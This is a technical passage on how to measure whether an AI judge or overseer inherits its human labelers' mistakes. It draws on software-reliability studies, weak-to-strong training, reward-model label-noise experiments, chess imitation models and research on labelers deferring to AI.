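Sorting the answers into groups by the overseer's confidence and sampling from each group can make the estimate more precise, even if the confidence scores are poorly calibrated. Precision also depends on how the checks are divided among the groups. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* simulated audits of GPT-5.5's exam answers with 200 checks, and the typical error was 2.5 percentage points when each group's share of the checks matched its size, compared with 4.6 points when every group got the same number. An evaluator who suspects a particular blind spot, such as answers that cite a source, can still check extra answers of that kind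 and then weight each group by its actual size in the overall estimate.

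## Telling inherited errors from other causes of overlap

After counting the joint errors, auditors need to find out what caused them. In the running example, the labelers and the overseer were both wrong on 90 of 1,000 answers, 60 more than expected if their errors were independent. Better labels would reduce this excess if the overseer learned those mistakes from its labelers, but would help much less if both find the same answers hard to judge.

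### Shared difficulty

Engineers who study software reliability faced the same problem in the 1980s. For critical systems, some developers had separate teams write several versions of one program, then chose the output by a vote among the versions. They hoped that teams that never spoke to each other would make unrelated mistakes.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs' failures can be correlated even if the teams that write them work completely independently. They define an input's difficulty as the share of all the programs that teams might have written that would fail on it. Two independently written programs fail independently on any one input, but not over a whole set of inputs, because a failure by one suggests that the input is hard, which makes a failure by the other more likely.

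Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, review this result and a later generalization by Littlewood and Miller, which also covers programs written by different methods. Applied to two judges, it says:

joint error rate = (first judge's error rate × second judge's error rate) + covariance of difficulty

The covariance is positive when items that are hard for one judge tend to be hard for the other, and it can be negative if each finds easy what the other finds hard. In Eckhardt and Lee's original version, both programs come from the same population, so the covariance becomes the variance of difficulty across inputs. This variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

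Suppose two judges each err on 5% of the items in one half of a test and 35% in the other, and their errors are independent within each half. Each judge's overall error rate is 20%, so if we ignored difficulty, we would expect both to err on 4% of items. But the error rate in each half is 15 points from the average, which gives a variance of 0.15² = 0.0225 and raises the joint error rate to 6.25%. Error consistency is then (0.725 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.14, even though neither judge learned from the other.

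The effect can be far larger when judges are accurate and their few errors fall on a few hard items. In an example by Littlewood and colleagues, programs fail on 0.58% of inputs on average, and all the failures occur within the same 1% of inputs. Two such programs fail together on 0.37% of inputs, more than 100 times the rate expected if they failed independently.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption on real programs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it ran on a million more, and Knight and Leveson compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

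Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. Programs from different universities also failed together, in one case on 325 tests.

Some of these failures came from misconceptions that several students shared. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false at the limited precision they used. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to prevent such faults. Recruiting a second group of labelers in another city may also do little to make the two groups' errors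 independent.

When there are only two possible verdicts, a hard answer can at worst reduce a judge to guessing, which is wrong half the time. If difficulty were the only cause of the overlap, the labelers would be wrong on at most about half of the overseer's errors. In the running example they are wrong on 90 of 150, or 60%, and chance would produce a share that high less than 1% of the time. So either some answers mislead the labelers into being wrong more than half the time, or one judge's verdicts have influenced the other's.

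### Three basic controls

All three controls use the same held-out items and answer key as the main measurement. The models will differ in accuracy, so it is best to report each model's error rate separately for the items the labelers got wrong and the items they got right.

The easiest control is to test the same model before it is trained on the labels. Suppose the pretrained model, given a suitable prompt, is wrong on 40% of the items the labelers got wrong and 10% of the items they got right. Most of the overlap then existed before training, so the labels can't have caused it. If the model is instead wrong on 40% of both, it was close to guessing, and its errors had no relation to the labelers' errors. The overlap then appeared during training, but the labelers' errors may not have caused it, because a model that learns the task can start to fail mainly on hard items, which labelers also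 tend to get wrong.

Another control is a copy of the same model trained on correct answers for the same training items. Any overlap that this copy has with the labelers must come from something other than their mistakes. The drawback is the cost, because it requires an answer key for the training set as well as the test. Wrong labels can also make a model worse in general, without passing on any particular mistake. To allow for this, an evaluator can train one more copy on correct answers with the same number of random mistakes mixed in. (Planting chosen mistakes is a stricter version of the same idea.)

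In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained large language models on labels from small ones, and trained copies of the large models on correct answers for comparison. On test items that the small model got wrong and the copy got right, the large model trained on the small model's labels was right 71.9% of the time, averaged over 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. Some of its errors on the other 28% are probably inherited from the small model, but others may reflect the differences that always arise between two training runs.

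The remaining control is a group of people who did not label the training data. If the overseer's errors overlap with theirs as much as with its own labelers', the overlap isn't due to anything peculiar to its labelers. The overseer may still have inherited the errors if most people make them. The comparison is fair only if both groups are about equally accurate and had the same instructions and time.

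### Swapping the labelers

The most informative design trains two copies of one model on different people's labels and tests whether each copy makes its own group's mistakes. It has five steps:

1. Groups A and B label the same training items, without seeing each other's labels or any AI output.
2. The evaluator trains copy A on group A's labels and copy B on group B's, with identical settings.
3. Both groups and both copies judge a held-out set that has an answer key.
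4. The evaluator counts the errors that each copy shares with each group.
5. For each copy, the evaluator subtracts the errors it shares with the other group from those it shares with its own, then averages the two results.

The table gives an invented example with 1,000 held-out answers. Each group is wrong on 200 answers and each copy on 150, as in the running example.

| Held-out answers | Number | Copy A wrong | Copy B wrong |
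|---|---|---|---|
| Only group A wrong | 100 | 36 | 18 |
| Only group B wrong | 100 | 20 | 38 |
| Both groups wrong | 100 | 54 | 52 |
| Neither group wrong | 700 | 40 | 42 |

Copy A shares 90 errors with group A and 74 with group B, a difference of 16. Copy B shares 90 with group B and 70 with group A, a difference of 20. The average difference is 18, plus or minus about 9 from item sampling. About 18 of each copy's 60 excess joint errors therefore come from training on one group's labels rather than the other's.

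Both copies are necessary because comparing them cancels out the effects of difficulty and pretraining, which are the same for both. For example, if group A's mistakes happened to fall on harder answers, copies A and B would both share more errors with group A than with group B.

Misconceptions that both groups hold also cancel, even if the copies learned them from the labels, so the 18 is closer to a minimum for inherited errors than to a total. Splitting one pool of labelers at random is a weak test because the two halves will mostly have the same blind spots. The swap can detect more when the groups differ in training, country or instructions. Results also vary between training runs, so the evaluator should train several copies per group and check that the effect is larger than the variation between copies trained on the same labels.

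The next table shows what each cause would produce in each comparison if it were the only one at work.

| Cause of overlap | Model before training | Copy trained on correct answers | Other people | Labeler swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared difficulty | Overlap | Overlap | As much overlap | No own-group effect |
| Misconceptions from pretraining | Overlap | Some overlap | As much overlap | No own-group effect |
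| Inherited, peculiar to these labelers | None | None | Less overlap | Own-group effect |
| Inherited, common to most people | None | None | As much overlap | No own-group effect |
| Labelers followed a similar AI | Overlap | Some overlap | Less, if they had no AI | Both copies closer to the group that used AI |

Overlap will usually have more than one cause. The swap can't detect inherited mistakes that most people make, so the copy trained on correct answers provides the best evidence for those.

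### Image classifiers trained on human mistakes

Liu and colleagues came close to a labeler swap when they compared image classifiers with the people who labeled the classifiers' training data. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, such as cat and truck, with known correct labels. A second dataset, CIFAR-N, adds three error-prone human labels to each training image. The researchers trained classifiers on 40,000 of these images and tested them on another 10,000.

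Every classifier was more accurate than the people it learned from (84.5% to 90.0%, compared with about 82%). The most accurate one used Co-teaching, in which two networks select probably correct labels for each other.

The classifiers' mistakes resembled one another's much more than they resembled people's. Liu and colleagues reported how often at least one member of a pair was correct, which also shows how often both were wrong. A classifier trained with plain cross-entropy, the ordinary way to train a classifier to predict its labels, was 85.0% accurate. This classifier and one set of human labels were both wrong on 4.2% of images, compared with 2.7% expected by chance. The same classifier and the Co-teaching classifier were both wrong on 7.7%, compared with 1.5% expected by chance. Its error consistency was about 0.10 with the human labels and 0.56 with the Co-teaching classifier.

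An error consistency of 0.10 is less than the 0.14 that difficulty alone produced in the earlier example, so difficulty could explain it without any inherited errors. Liu and colleagues also found a direct sign of shared difficulty: both people and classifiers did worse on images that people took longer to label or disagreed about. However, the classifiers' confidence strongly predicted their own accuracy but hardly predicted people's.

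In another experiment, each classifier learned from only one of the three sets of labels. On balanced test sets, the classifiers' similarity scores with people were between 0.46 and 0.49, where 0.50 means no overlap beyond chance. These scores don't quite match the small positive overlap in the pairing results, but both results suggest at most a little copying. No classifier's scores with the three sets of human labels differed by more than 0.03, so none clearly resembled its own labelers more than the other labelers.

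The classifiers' scores with one another were much higher, from 0.59 to 1.00. Classifiers trained by the same method scored only 0.61 to 0.71 with one another, while some pairs trained by different methods scored above 0.88. The high scores fall into three blocks, as one would expect if classifiers resembled each other most when they had learned from the same set of labels. If so, the labels affected which mistakes the classifiers made without making them resemble human mistakes. Changing the type of network did not alter the main result.

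Twelve of the 13 methods try to limit the effect of wrong labels, which would hide some inheritance. The thirteenth, plain cross-entropy, has no such correction, but its scores with people were about the same, so noise-resistant training can't be the whole explanation.

The kind of mistake probably matters more. A majority vote of the three human labels was right on 91% of images, compared with about 82% for a single label. If the mistakes were independent slips, the vote would have been only slightly more accurate, so most of them probably were slips, which left little for a classifier to inherit. The three sets of labels also came from the same pool of crowdworkers, so they are a poor choice for a swap.

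CIFAR images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so people can mislabel one just because they can't make it out. A labeler who prefers confident answers with false citations is instead making a systematic error. The study provides good evidence that a model can average out scattered human mistakes, but little evidence about whether it would learn that preference.

### Common pretraining

Most language models learn from much the same text before anyone trains them to judge answers. They may therefore share mistakes with one another, and with the people who wrote that text, regardless of who labels the later training data.

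Goel and colleagues measure the similarity of two models with Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It has the same formula as error consistency, but it uses the probability that each model gives to every answer option, and it treats different wrong answers as disagreement. For each question, one multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. If *c₁* and *c₂* are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, then for questions with *k* options:

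expected = c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) / (k − 1)

The second term assumes that independent models would spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. If there are four options and both models give the correct one an average probability of 0.7, expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. If the observed agreement is 0.64, CAPA is (0.64 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.25.

When there are two possible verdicts and no probabilities, CAPA is the same as error consistency. It is therefore most useful for overseers that report a probability. The split of the labelers' votes could serve as the labelers' probabilities.

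Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare 130 language models on two collections of multiple-choice questions. They grouped the models by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so shared difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Goel and colleagues caution that they found only correlations, because nobody has a good way to make a model less similar to others without also making it less capable.

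Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, both among 349 models on the public leaderboard that Goel and colleagues used and among 71 models on a different one. On the first leaderboard, two models gave the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and about 8 points more often if they had the same architecture. More accurate pairs still made more similar errors after controlling for company and architecture. Common origins are not always public, though. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them.

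These studies compare models with each other, so they show that it's risky to treat a second model as an independent check, but not that models share mistakes with labelers. Testing the overseer's base model before training would check this directly, as researchers have done with the values that reward models inherit from their base models.

Current models' errors still overlap heavily. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict but write no text. All five judged the same 5,003 combinations of a text and a grading criterion, taken from seven benchmarks with human labels.

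On all seven test sets that mainly used graded scales, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. In one comparison on replies by AI assistants, the average agreement was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and labels, measured by a version of kappa that penalizes large differences more than small ones. From each set, Rao and Callison-Burch then took the 12 wrong verdicts about which a decision model called Jev was most confident, for a total of 84. The LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time. The chance rate was 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave that verdict to other texts with the same criterion and human label. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

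Overlapping errors could mean that the judges share blind spots, but wrong human labels would produce the same pattern, as they may have done with the résumé ratings. When a label is wrong, judges who all answer correctly appear to share an error. Of Jev's 72 most confident errors on items with several human raters, 62 were on items where those raters disagreed, so the labels are at least open to doubt. The other ten, on which the raters were unanimous, are better evidence that the judges were wrong.

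The raters may also have followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out. On six of the seven sets, Jev and all three LLM judges gave lower average ratings than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch say that their data can't show whether this comes from missing conventions, shared training, or a general tendency to avoid top ratings. They suggest giving untrained people the same instructions as the judges. If those people also gave low ratings, the instructions would be the likely cause.

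The human labels in this study also serve as the answer key, so the study can't show how much either kind of judge's errors overlap with those of its labelers.

### When labelers follow an AI

Overlap can also arise when labelers accept an AI system's mistakes. Labelers often see the system's answer, explanation or suggested verdict before they give their own.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that measured this. The models are obsolete, but the results are about people. In one experiment, 192 online participants each answered four two-option questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They recorded a probability for each answer, discussed the question with a language model and then gave a final probability. They knew the model was usually but not always right. When the researchers asked it directly beforehand, it had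 answered three of each participant's four questions correctly.

On average, participants moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong. A wrong answer from the model roughly doubled the odds they gave to that answer, while a correct one multiplied the odds by about 4.5. Someone who began at 50% would end at 69% if the model's answer was wrong and 82% if it was correct. Participants could therefore tell correct answers from wrong ones to some extent, but not well enough to improve on the model. They were right on 71% of questions after the discussion, compared with 75% for the model alone.

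Showing participants the model's arguments for both answers made them follow it less. Their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, although they did better on the questions the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that last comparison, so it needs confirmation.

More time did not solve the problem. In the second experiment, 106 paid freelancers each worked through 48 questions, researching each one online for about 20 minutes. Both groups became more confident in the AI's answers afterwards, even when those answers were wrong. The groups were right on 73% and 74% of questions, while the AI was right on 75%. Recchia and colleagues chose questions that people without specialist knowledge would find hard, so labelers who know their subject would probably defer less to the AI.

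Even partial deference can greatly increase overlap. Suppose that labelers working alone are wrong on 20% of answers, an AI assistant is wrong on 15%, and their errors are independent. The labelers then start accepting the assistant's verdict on 30% of answers, chosen at random. The overseer is the same model as the assistant and gives the same verdicts.

| Result per 1,000 answers | Labelers alone | Labelers with the assistant |
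|---|---|---|
| Labelers wrong | 200 | 185 |
| Overseer wrong | 150 | 150 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 66 |
| Human agreement score | 71% | 80% |

The labelers become slightly more accurate and the overseer doesn't change, but their joint errors more than double. Someone who saw only the higher agreement score might conclude that the overseer had improved. An overseer from another company could produce a weaker version of this effect, because different companies' models make many of the same mistakes. If developers then train a new overseer on these labels, it can inherit the assistant's mistakes through the labelers.

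The best way to measure deference is to decide at random, for each item, whether the labeler sees the AI's output. The difference in the labelers' overlap with the overseer between the two sets of items is the effect of showing the output. Asking for a verdict both before and after showing the output, as Recchia and colleagues did, also reveals which verdicts changed, though labelers may be reluctant to abandon a verdict they have already given.

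Neither method works if labelers privately consult a chatbot. Recchia and colleagues told the freelancers not to use one and had them record their screens. For labels that already exist, the evaluator can ask people to judge a random sample again under supervision and without AI. If these people are about as accurate as the original labelers but their errors overlap much less with the overseer's, it is plausible that the original labelers deferred to an AI. The same result would appear if the overseer had inherited mistakes peculiar to the original labelers, so the evaluator should also test the overseer's base model, which has not been trained on the labels. The base model would show the overlap only if the labelers had followed a similar AI.

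## Measuring how overlap changes with imitation training

Swapping labelers shows how much overlap comes from one group's labels, but not how the overlap changes during training. A developer also needs to know this to decide when to stop training or whether to buy more labels. An evaluator can measure the change by saving copies of the overseer at intervals during training (checkpoints) and running each one on the same held-out items.

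### Two agreement curves

For each checkpoint, the evaluator calculates how often the overseer agrees with the labelers, separately for the answers the labelers labeled correctly and the ones they mislabeled. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 answers, of which the labelers mislabeled 200. The row for 20,000 labels matches the running example.

| Training labels seen | Agreement where labelers are right | Agreement where labelers are wrong | Human agreement score | Overseer's accuracy |
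|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 40% | 64% | 68% |
| 5,000 | 90% | 30% | 78% | 86% |
| 20,000 | 92.5% | 45% | 83% | 85% |
| 80,000 | 95% | 70% | 90% | 82% |

The human agreement score rises throughout training, but accuracy peaks at 5,000 labels, so a developer who tracked only agreement would keep training past that peak. Copied errors can appear only on items the labelers got wrong, where the overseer is also wrong whenever it agrees with them. Agreement on these items falls at first, as the overseer learns the task, and then climbs from 30% to 70%.

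The rise in overlap during training is better evidence of copying than the overlap at any single checkpoint. Hard items cause some of the overlap at every checkpoint, but they don't become harder during training. Nor is training simply making the overseer worse, because its error rate on items the labelers got right falls from 10% to 5%. Training the same model on correct answers instead provides a further check, because overlap should not rise in that run.

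Using the same items at every checkpoint also makes the comparison more precise. Between 5,000 and 20,000 labels, joint errors rise from 60 to 90. If 40 answers changed from right to wrong and 10 changed back, the increase of 30 has a margin of error of about 13. The margin would be about 19 with a fresh set of 200 labeler errors at each checkpoint. The test items must stay out of the training data, or the second curve will partly measure memorization. If the task allows several wrong verdicts, only identical ones should count as agreement.

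The evaluator can then repeat the run with models of different sizes and with different kinds of label error. To vary the kind of error, the evaluator starts from correct labels and introduces errors at a fixed rate, changing only which items are mislabeled. Any difference between the resulting curves comes from the kind of error.

### Small models in place of human labelers

OpenAI's weak-to-strong study of 2023 varied all of these things. Its models are long out of date, and it used a small model as the labeler, but it remains a very useful account of how copying depends on the errors in the labels. Burns and colleagues followed three steps for each task:

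1. They trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers for half of the data, then had it label the other half.
2. They trained a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could do.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. The tasks were 22 language benchmarks, which the team turned into two-way choices, along with chess puzzles and the preference data behind ChatGPT's reward models. To summarize each result, the study introduced the performance gap recovered:

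performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy)

A value of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as one trained on correct answers. In the running example, the labelers are right on 80% of answers and the overseer on 85%. If a copy of the overseer trained on correct answers reached 95%, the gap recovered would be 5/15, or 0.33.

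This figure does not measure error overlap. The overseer's five-point lead comes from correcting 110 of the labelers' errors and adding 60 of its own. An overseer that corrected only 50 and added none would have the same accuracy and recover the same share of the gap, but it would repeat 150 of the labelers' errors instead of 90.

Students almost always beat their supervisors. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. On chess puzzles, the share recovered was near zero with the smallest supervisors and above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. Results were worst on reward modeling, where students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and rarely more than 20%. The "correct" answers in that task were human preferences, so the result measures how far students copied the small model's errors, not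 errors in the preferences themselves.

### How much the students copied

Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. With only two possible verdicts, the bounds calculated earlier imply that students and supervisors made some of the same errors.

Copying also increased late in training. On the reward-modeling task, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then began to fall well before it finished its first pass through the data. It had not seen any label twice, so the drop can't have come from memorizing individual labels. The student was apparently learning patterns in the supervisor's mistakes and applying them to new items. When the two models were close in size, accuracy usually kept rising.

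Burns and colleagues also measured what students lost by training too long. On the language tasks, stopping when true accuracy peaked recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, and 10 points more than stopping when the student best matched the supervisor's labels on held-out items. A developer who uses the human agreement score to decide when to stop is following the second rule, and so stops too late. Finding the best stopping point requires the correct labels, so the researchers used it only to diagnose the problem and did not propose it as a training method.

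Larger students copied fewer errors, although they had more capacity to learn them. The trend was strongest on the items the supervisor got wrong. One explanation is that smaller models' mistakes are hard for pretrained models to fit with limited data. A simpler explanation is that larger models make fewer mistakes of their own. When only two verdicts are possible, a student that doesn't copy an error gives the right answer, so a more accurate student will also appear to copy fewer errors.

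Even when students repeated errors, their internal activations contained better information than their answers did. On a subset of the language tasks, a simple classifier trained with correct answers on a pretrained model's activations averaged 72% accuracy. After the model was trained on the supervisor's flawed labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%. Training the whole model on correct answers gave 82%. A developer with a few trusted labels may therefore be able to undo some of the copying.

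### Letting the student disagree

To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added what they call an auxiliary confidence loss. In ordinary training, the student's prediction moves towards the supervisor's label. With the confidence loss, it moves towards a mixture of that label and the student's own current verdict:

training target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own verdict

Suppose the student gives an 80% probability that an answer is correct, but the label is "incorrect". If "correct" counts as 1 and "incorrect" as 0, ordinary training moves the student's probability from 0.8 towards 0. If the student's own answer, "correct", instead gets a weight α of 0.75, the value for the largest students, the target becomes 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, so the student's probability barely changes. The weight α starts at zero and grows over the first fifth of training, so the student can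 first learn the task from the labels.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the method raised the median gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students agreed with the supervisor less, mainly on items the supervisor had got wrong. In a few cases, students agreed with the correct answers more often than with their training labels. When the student was small, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training.

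It also relies on the student's confident verdicts being right. The loss reinforces any confident verdict, so it would equally protect a misconception from pretraining, including one the student shares with its labelers.

### Which errors students learn

The study's appendix compares labels with the same error rate but different kinds of error. In one experiment, the supervisor and student were simple classifiers that used the internal features of the same language model on science questions. The supervisor had access to only some of the features and the student had access to all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's labels exactly.

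The student largely did so, and was hardly more accurate than its supervisor. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random until the labels matched the supervisor's error rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They then added random flips to the verdicts of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, so training had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

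In another experiment, the researchers planted errors in the labels of the language tasks and trained the whole model. Depending on the version, they flipped labels at random, on the longest prompts, on the shortest prompts, on the items a well-trained model was least sure about, or on the items it got right with the most confidence. The share of the gap that students recovered varied greatly between versions. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout training. They learned the errors on the longest prompts much faster than a small model's natural mistakes, presumably because length is easy to detect. Human labelers' preference for long answers may be just as easy to detect, although it doesn't always lead labelers to the wrong answer.

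The last experiment made imitation trivial by adding the supervisor's verdict to every prompt as an opinion. The average share of the gap that students recovered then fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, though results varied widely between tasks.

Real prompts don't contain the labeler's verdict, but a model that can predict the verdict has much the same information. This is why Burns and colleagues warn that human errors may be easier to copy than a small model's. Larger students copied fewer of a small model's errors, but they might copy more of a human labeler's, because larger models are generally better at predicting people. The researchers suggest checking this by having people with limited knowledge, such as third graders, supervise the strongest models.

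### Why tolerance of random flips proves little

Several studies have found that reward models stay accurate when some training labels are wrong, which could suggest that labeler errors hardly matter. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public preference datasets and flipped 30% of the training labels at random. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, with most results above 90%. The lower figures are worse than they look, since a model with a best accuracy of 70% would keep 71% of it by guessing.

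The flips mainly made the models less confident, and their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. This follows from the arithmetic of random flips. If a share *p* of labels is flipped:

preference after flips = p + (1 − 2p) × preference before flips

Suppose labelers prefer the better of two answers 90% of the time. With 30% of labels flipped, the recorded preference is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 66%. A reward model that fits this exactly scores the better answer about 0.7 points higher than the other, compared with 2.2 points without the flips, but the order stays the same. Random flips can't reverse the order of any pair unless they affect more than half of the labels.

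Systematic errors can reverse it at a far lower overall rate. Suppose the worse answer is longer in 30% of pairs, and labelers always choose wrongly in those pairs and correctly in the rest. The table compares this with 30% random flips, for a reward model that has fully learned the most common verdict for each kind of pair.

| Wrong labels (30% in both cases) | Accuracy against the answer key | Human agreement score |
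|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 100% | 70% |
| All on pairs where the worse answer is longer | 70% | 100% |

The error rate is the same, but the human agreement score ranks the two models in the wrong order. Shen and colleagues tested their models on labels from the same datasets and on a separate benchmark. A bias shared by the training and test labels would have raised the measured accuracy on the dataset labels.

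Label errors described as "systematic" in this literature do not always lean in one direction. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on a seven-level scale that ran from one answer being significantly worse than the other to significantly better. Under what they call systematic shift noise, average accuracy on a standard benchmark was 84.6% even when every training label was wrong, compared with 84.3% for clean labels. But each label was equally likely to move one level up or one level down, so the errors largely canceled out. A one-level shift also cannot reverse a preference, though it can turn a slight one into a tie. The test therefore does not show what happens when labelers all lean the same way.

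The same paper also replaced labels with random ones. Accuracy was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels replaced, 75.7% with half replaced, and 53.2%, close to chance, with all replaced.

### Removing suspicious labels

If wrong labels cause the problem, one remedy is to detect them and exclude them from training. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by flipping labels in three preference datasets with a probability that depended on the item, which is more realistic than uniform flipping. Ordinary training did worse than all 16 methods designed to handle wrong labels, and the paper's own method did best overall. It looks for labels that conflict with the model's predictions for similar texts and excludes a fixed share of them. On one safety dataset, it reduced the average squared error from 0.089 to 0.057.

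The method assumes that correct labels fit in with their neighbors better than wrong ones do. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail if errors follow regular patterns as correct labels do, although they describe this as an adversarial case. A blind spot produces such errors without an adversary. If labelers approve nearly every false answer that cites a source, those wrong labels are consistent with one another, and the rare correct label looks suspicious.

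Filtering by the labeler's own consistency has the same weakness. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had a small model answer each mathematics question ten times. They kept only the questions where one answer came up often enough, then trained a much larger model on those. With a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model supervising a 67-billion-parameter one, accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 62.4% to 71.1%, and the share of the performance gap recovered rose from 51% to 83%.

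With Llama models on the same test, the share of the gap recovered rose from 7% to 99%. This increase looks more dramatic because the whole gap was only about 5.6 percentage points, so a gain of 5 points in accuracy closed nearly all of it. Anyone who reports the share of the gap recovered should also report the accuracies.

Strict filtering also removed the hard questions. On a more difficult test, the average difficulty of the remaining training questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the student became less accurate when the filtering was tightened beyond a certain point. Shi and colleagues therefore had the newly trained student answer the discarded questions, applied the same filter to its answers, and trained the original large model again on the combined set. This raised DeepSeek's accuracy on the grade-school problems a little further, to 72.9%.

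Consistency is a good guide to correctness when mistakes are scattered, because a model that is guessing gives different answers each time, but a model with a misconception gives the same wrong answer every time. Similarly, keeping only the items on which human labelers agree removes slips but leaves shared blind spots in the data.

### Models that imitate chess players

Chess is a rare case where researchers can study imitation of real people against a good answer key. Websites have recorded billions of human moves, and chess programs can evaluate how bad each move was because they play far better than any person.

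*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) describes Maia, a set of nine networks that predict human chess moves. Each network learned from 12 million games on the website Lichess between players at one rating level, and the levels ranged from about 1100 to about 1900. This is close to a labeler swap with nine groups. Each network predicted best for players at or near its own training level. The network trained on 1900-rated players matched 52.9% of the moves of players at that level but only 46% of the moves of 1100-rated players.

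Those figures combine good and bad moves. When the researchers separated moves by quality, every model was worse at predicting bad ones. The Maia models still predicted serious mistakes better than Leela, which has a similar network but learned by playing against itself. This suggests that learning from human games increased agreement with human errors. Search may explain some of the difference, because Leela searches ahead before it moves and Maia does not, and adding search made Maia worse at predicting people. *Maia-2* (2024), which covers all skill levels with a single model, predicted moves of most qualities better, but bad moves remained the hardest to predict.

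Human mistakes in chess are partly predictable. McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a player was about to make a blunder, defined as a move that lowers the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. It was right 71.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For common positions, another network predicted with 76.9% accuracy whether more than 10% of players would blunder.

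A chess model can predict people's mistakes and still play better than they do. The book *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that the Maia model trained on players rated around 1100 was itself rated 1487 in fast games on Lichess. A player with that rating would score roughly 90% of the points against an 1100-rated player. Maia plays the move it predicts is most likely, so it does not make a blunder that only a minority of players would make in a given position.

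*Transcendence* tested this mechanism directly by training networks on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks' choice of moves depends on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, a network picks each move with the probability it predicts for human players, and near 0 it nearly always picks the most likely move. The paper proves that, under its simplifying assumptions, a model that perfectly imitates the mix of players can't beat the best of them at a temperature of 1. Near 0, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of about 1500. Most of the gain came from large improvements in a few positions, which fits the idea that the model was leaving out occasional blunders.

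The network with a rating limit of 1500 did not surpass its players. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. They found that players' moves in common positions became less varied as the rating limit rose. If they are right, the errors that remain at 1500 are largely ones that players share. Another possible explanation is that these fairly small networks, which were given a list of moves rather than the board, could not have played much better whatever games they were trained on.

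Always choosing the most likely verdict also changes how often a judge repeats its labelers' mistakes. A judge that imitates its labelers perfectly and samples its verdicts will make each mistake as often as they do. If it instead always gives the most likely verdict, it will never make a mistake that 40% of labelers make, but will always make one that 60% of them make. An evaluator should therefore test an LLM judge at the temperature its developers use in practice.

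### When overlap grows and when it shrinks

These results suggest that if an overseer gives the most likely verdict, more training on the same labels moves its error rate on each kind of item it can recognize towards 0% if the labelers are usually right about that kind and towards 100% if they are usually wrong.

The rule also predicts where the second curve will level off. Suppose the labelers' 200 errors divide as follows.

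| Kind of answer | Number | Labelers wrong | Overseer wrong after long training | Joint errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelers usually right | 880 | 110 | 0 | 0 |
| Labelers usually wrong | 120 | 90 | 120 | 90 |

The overseer eventually repeats 90 of the labelers' 200 errors, the ones on kinds of items they usually get wrong, so the second curve levels off at 45%. It also makes 30 new errors on items of the same kinds that the labelers happened to judge correctly. Its accuracy is 88%, and more labels from the same people would not raise it.

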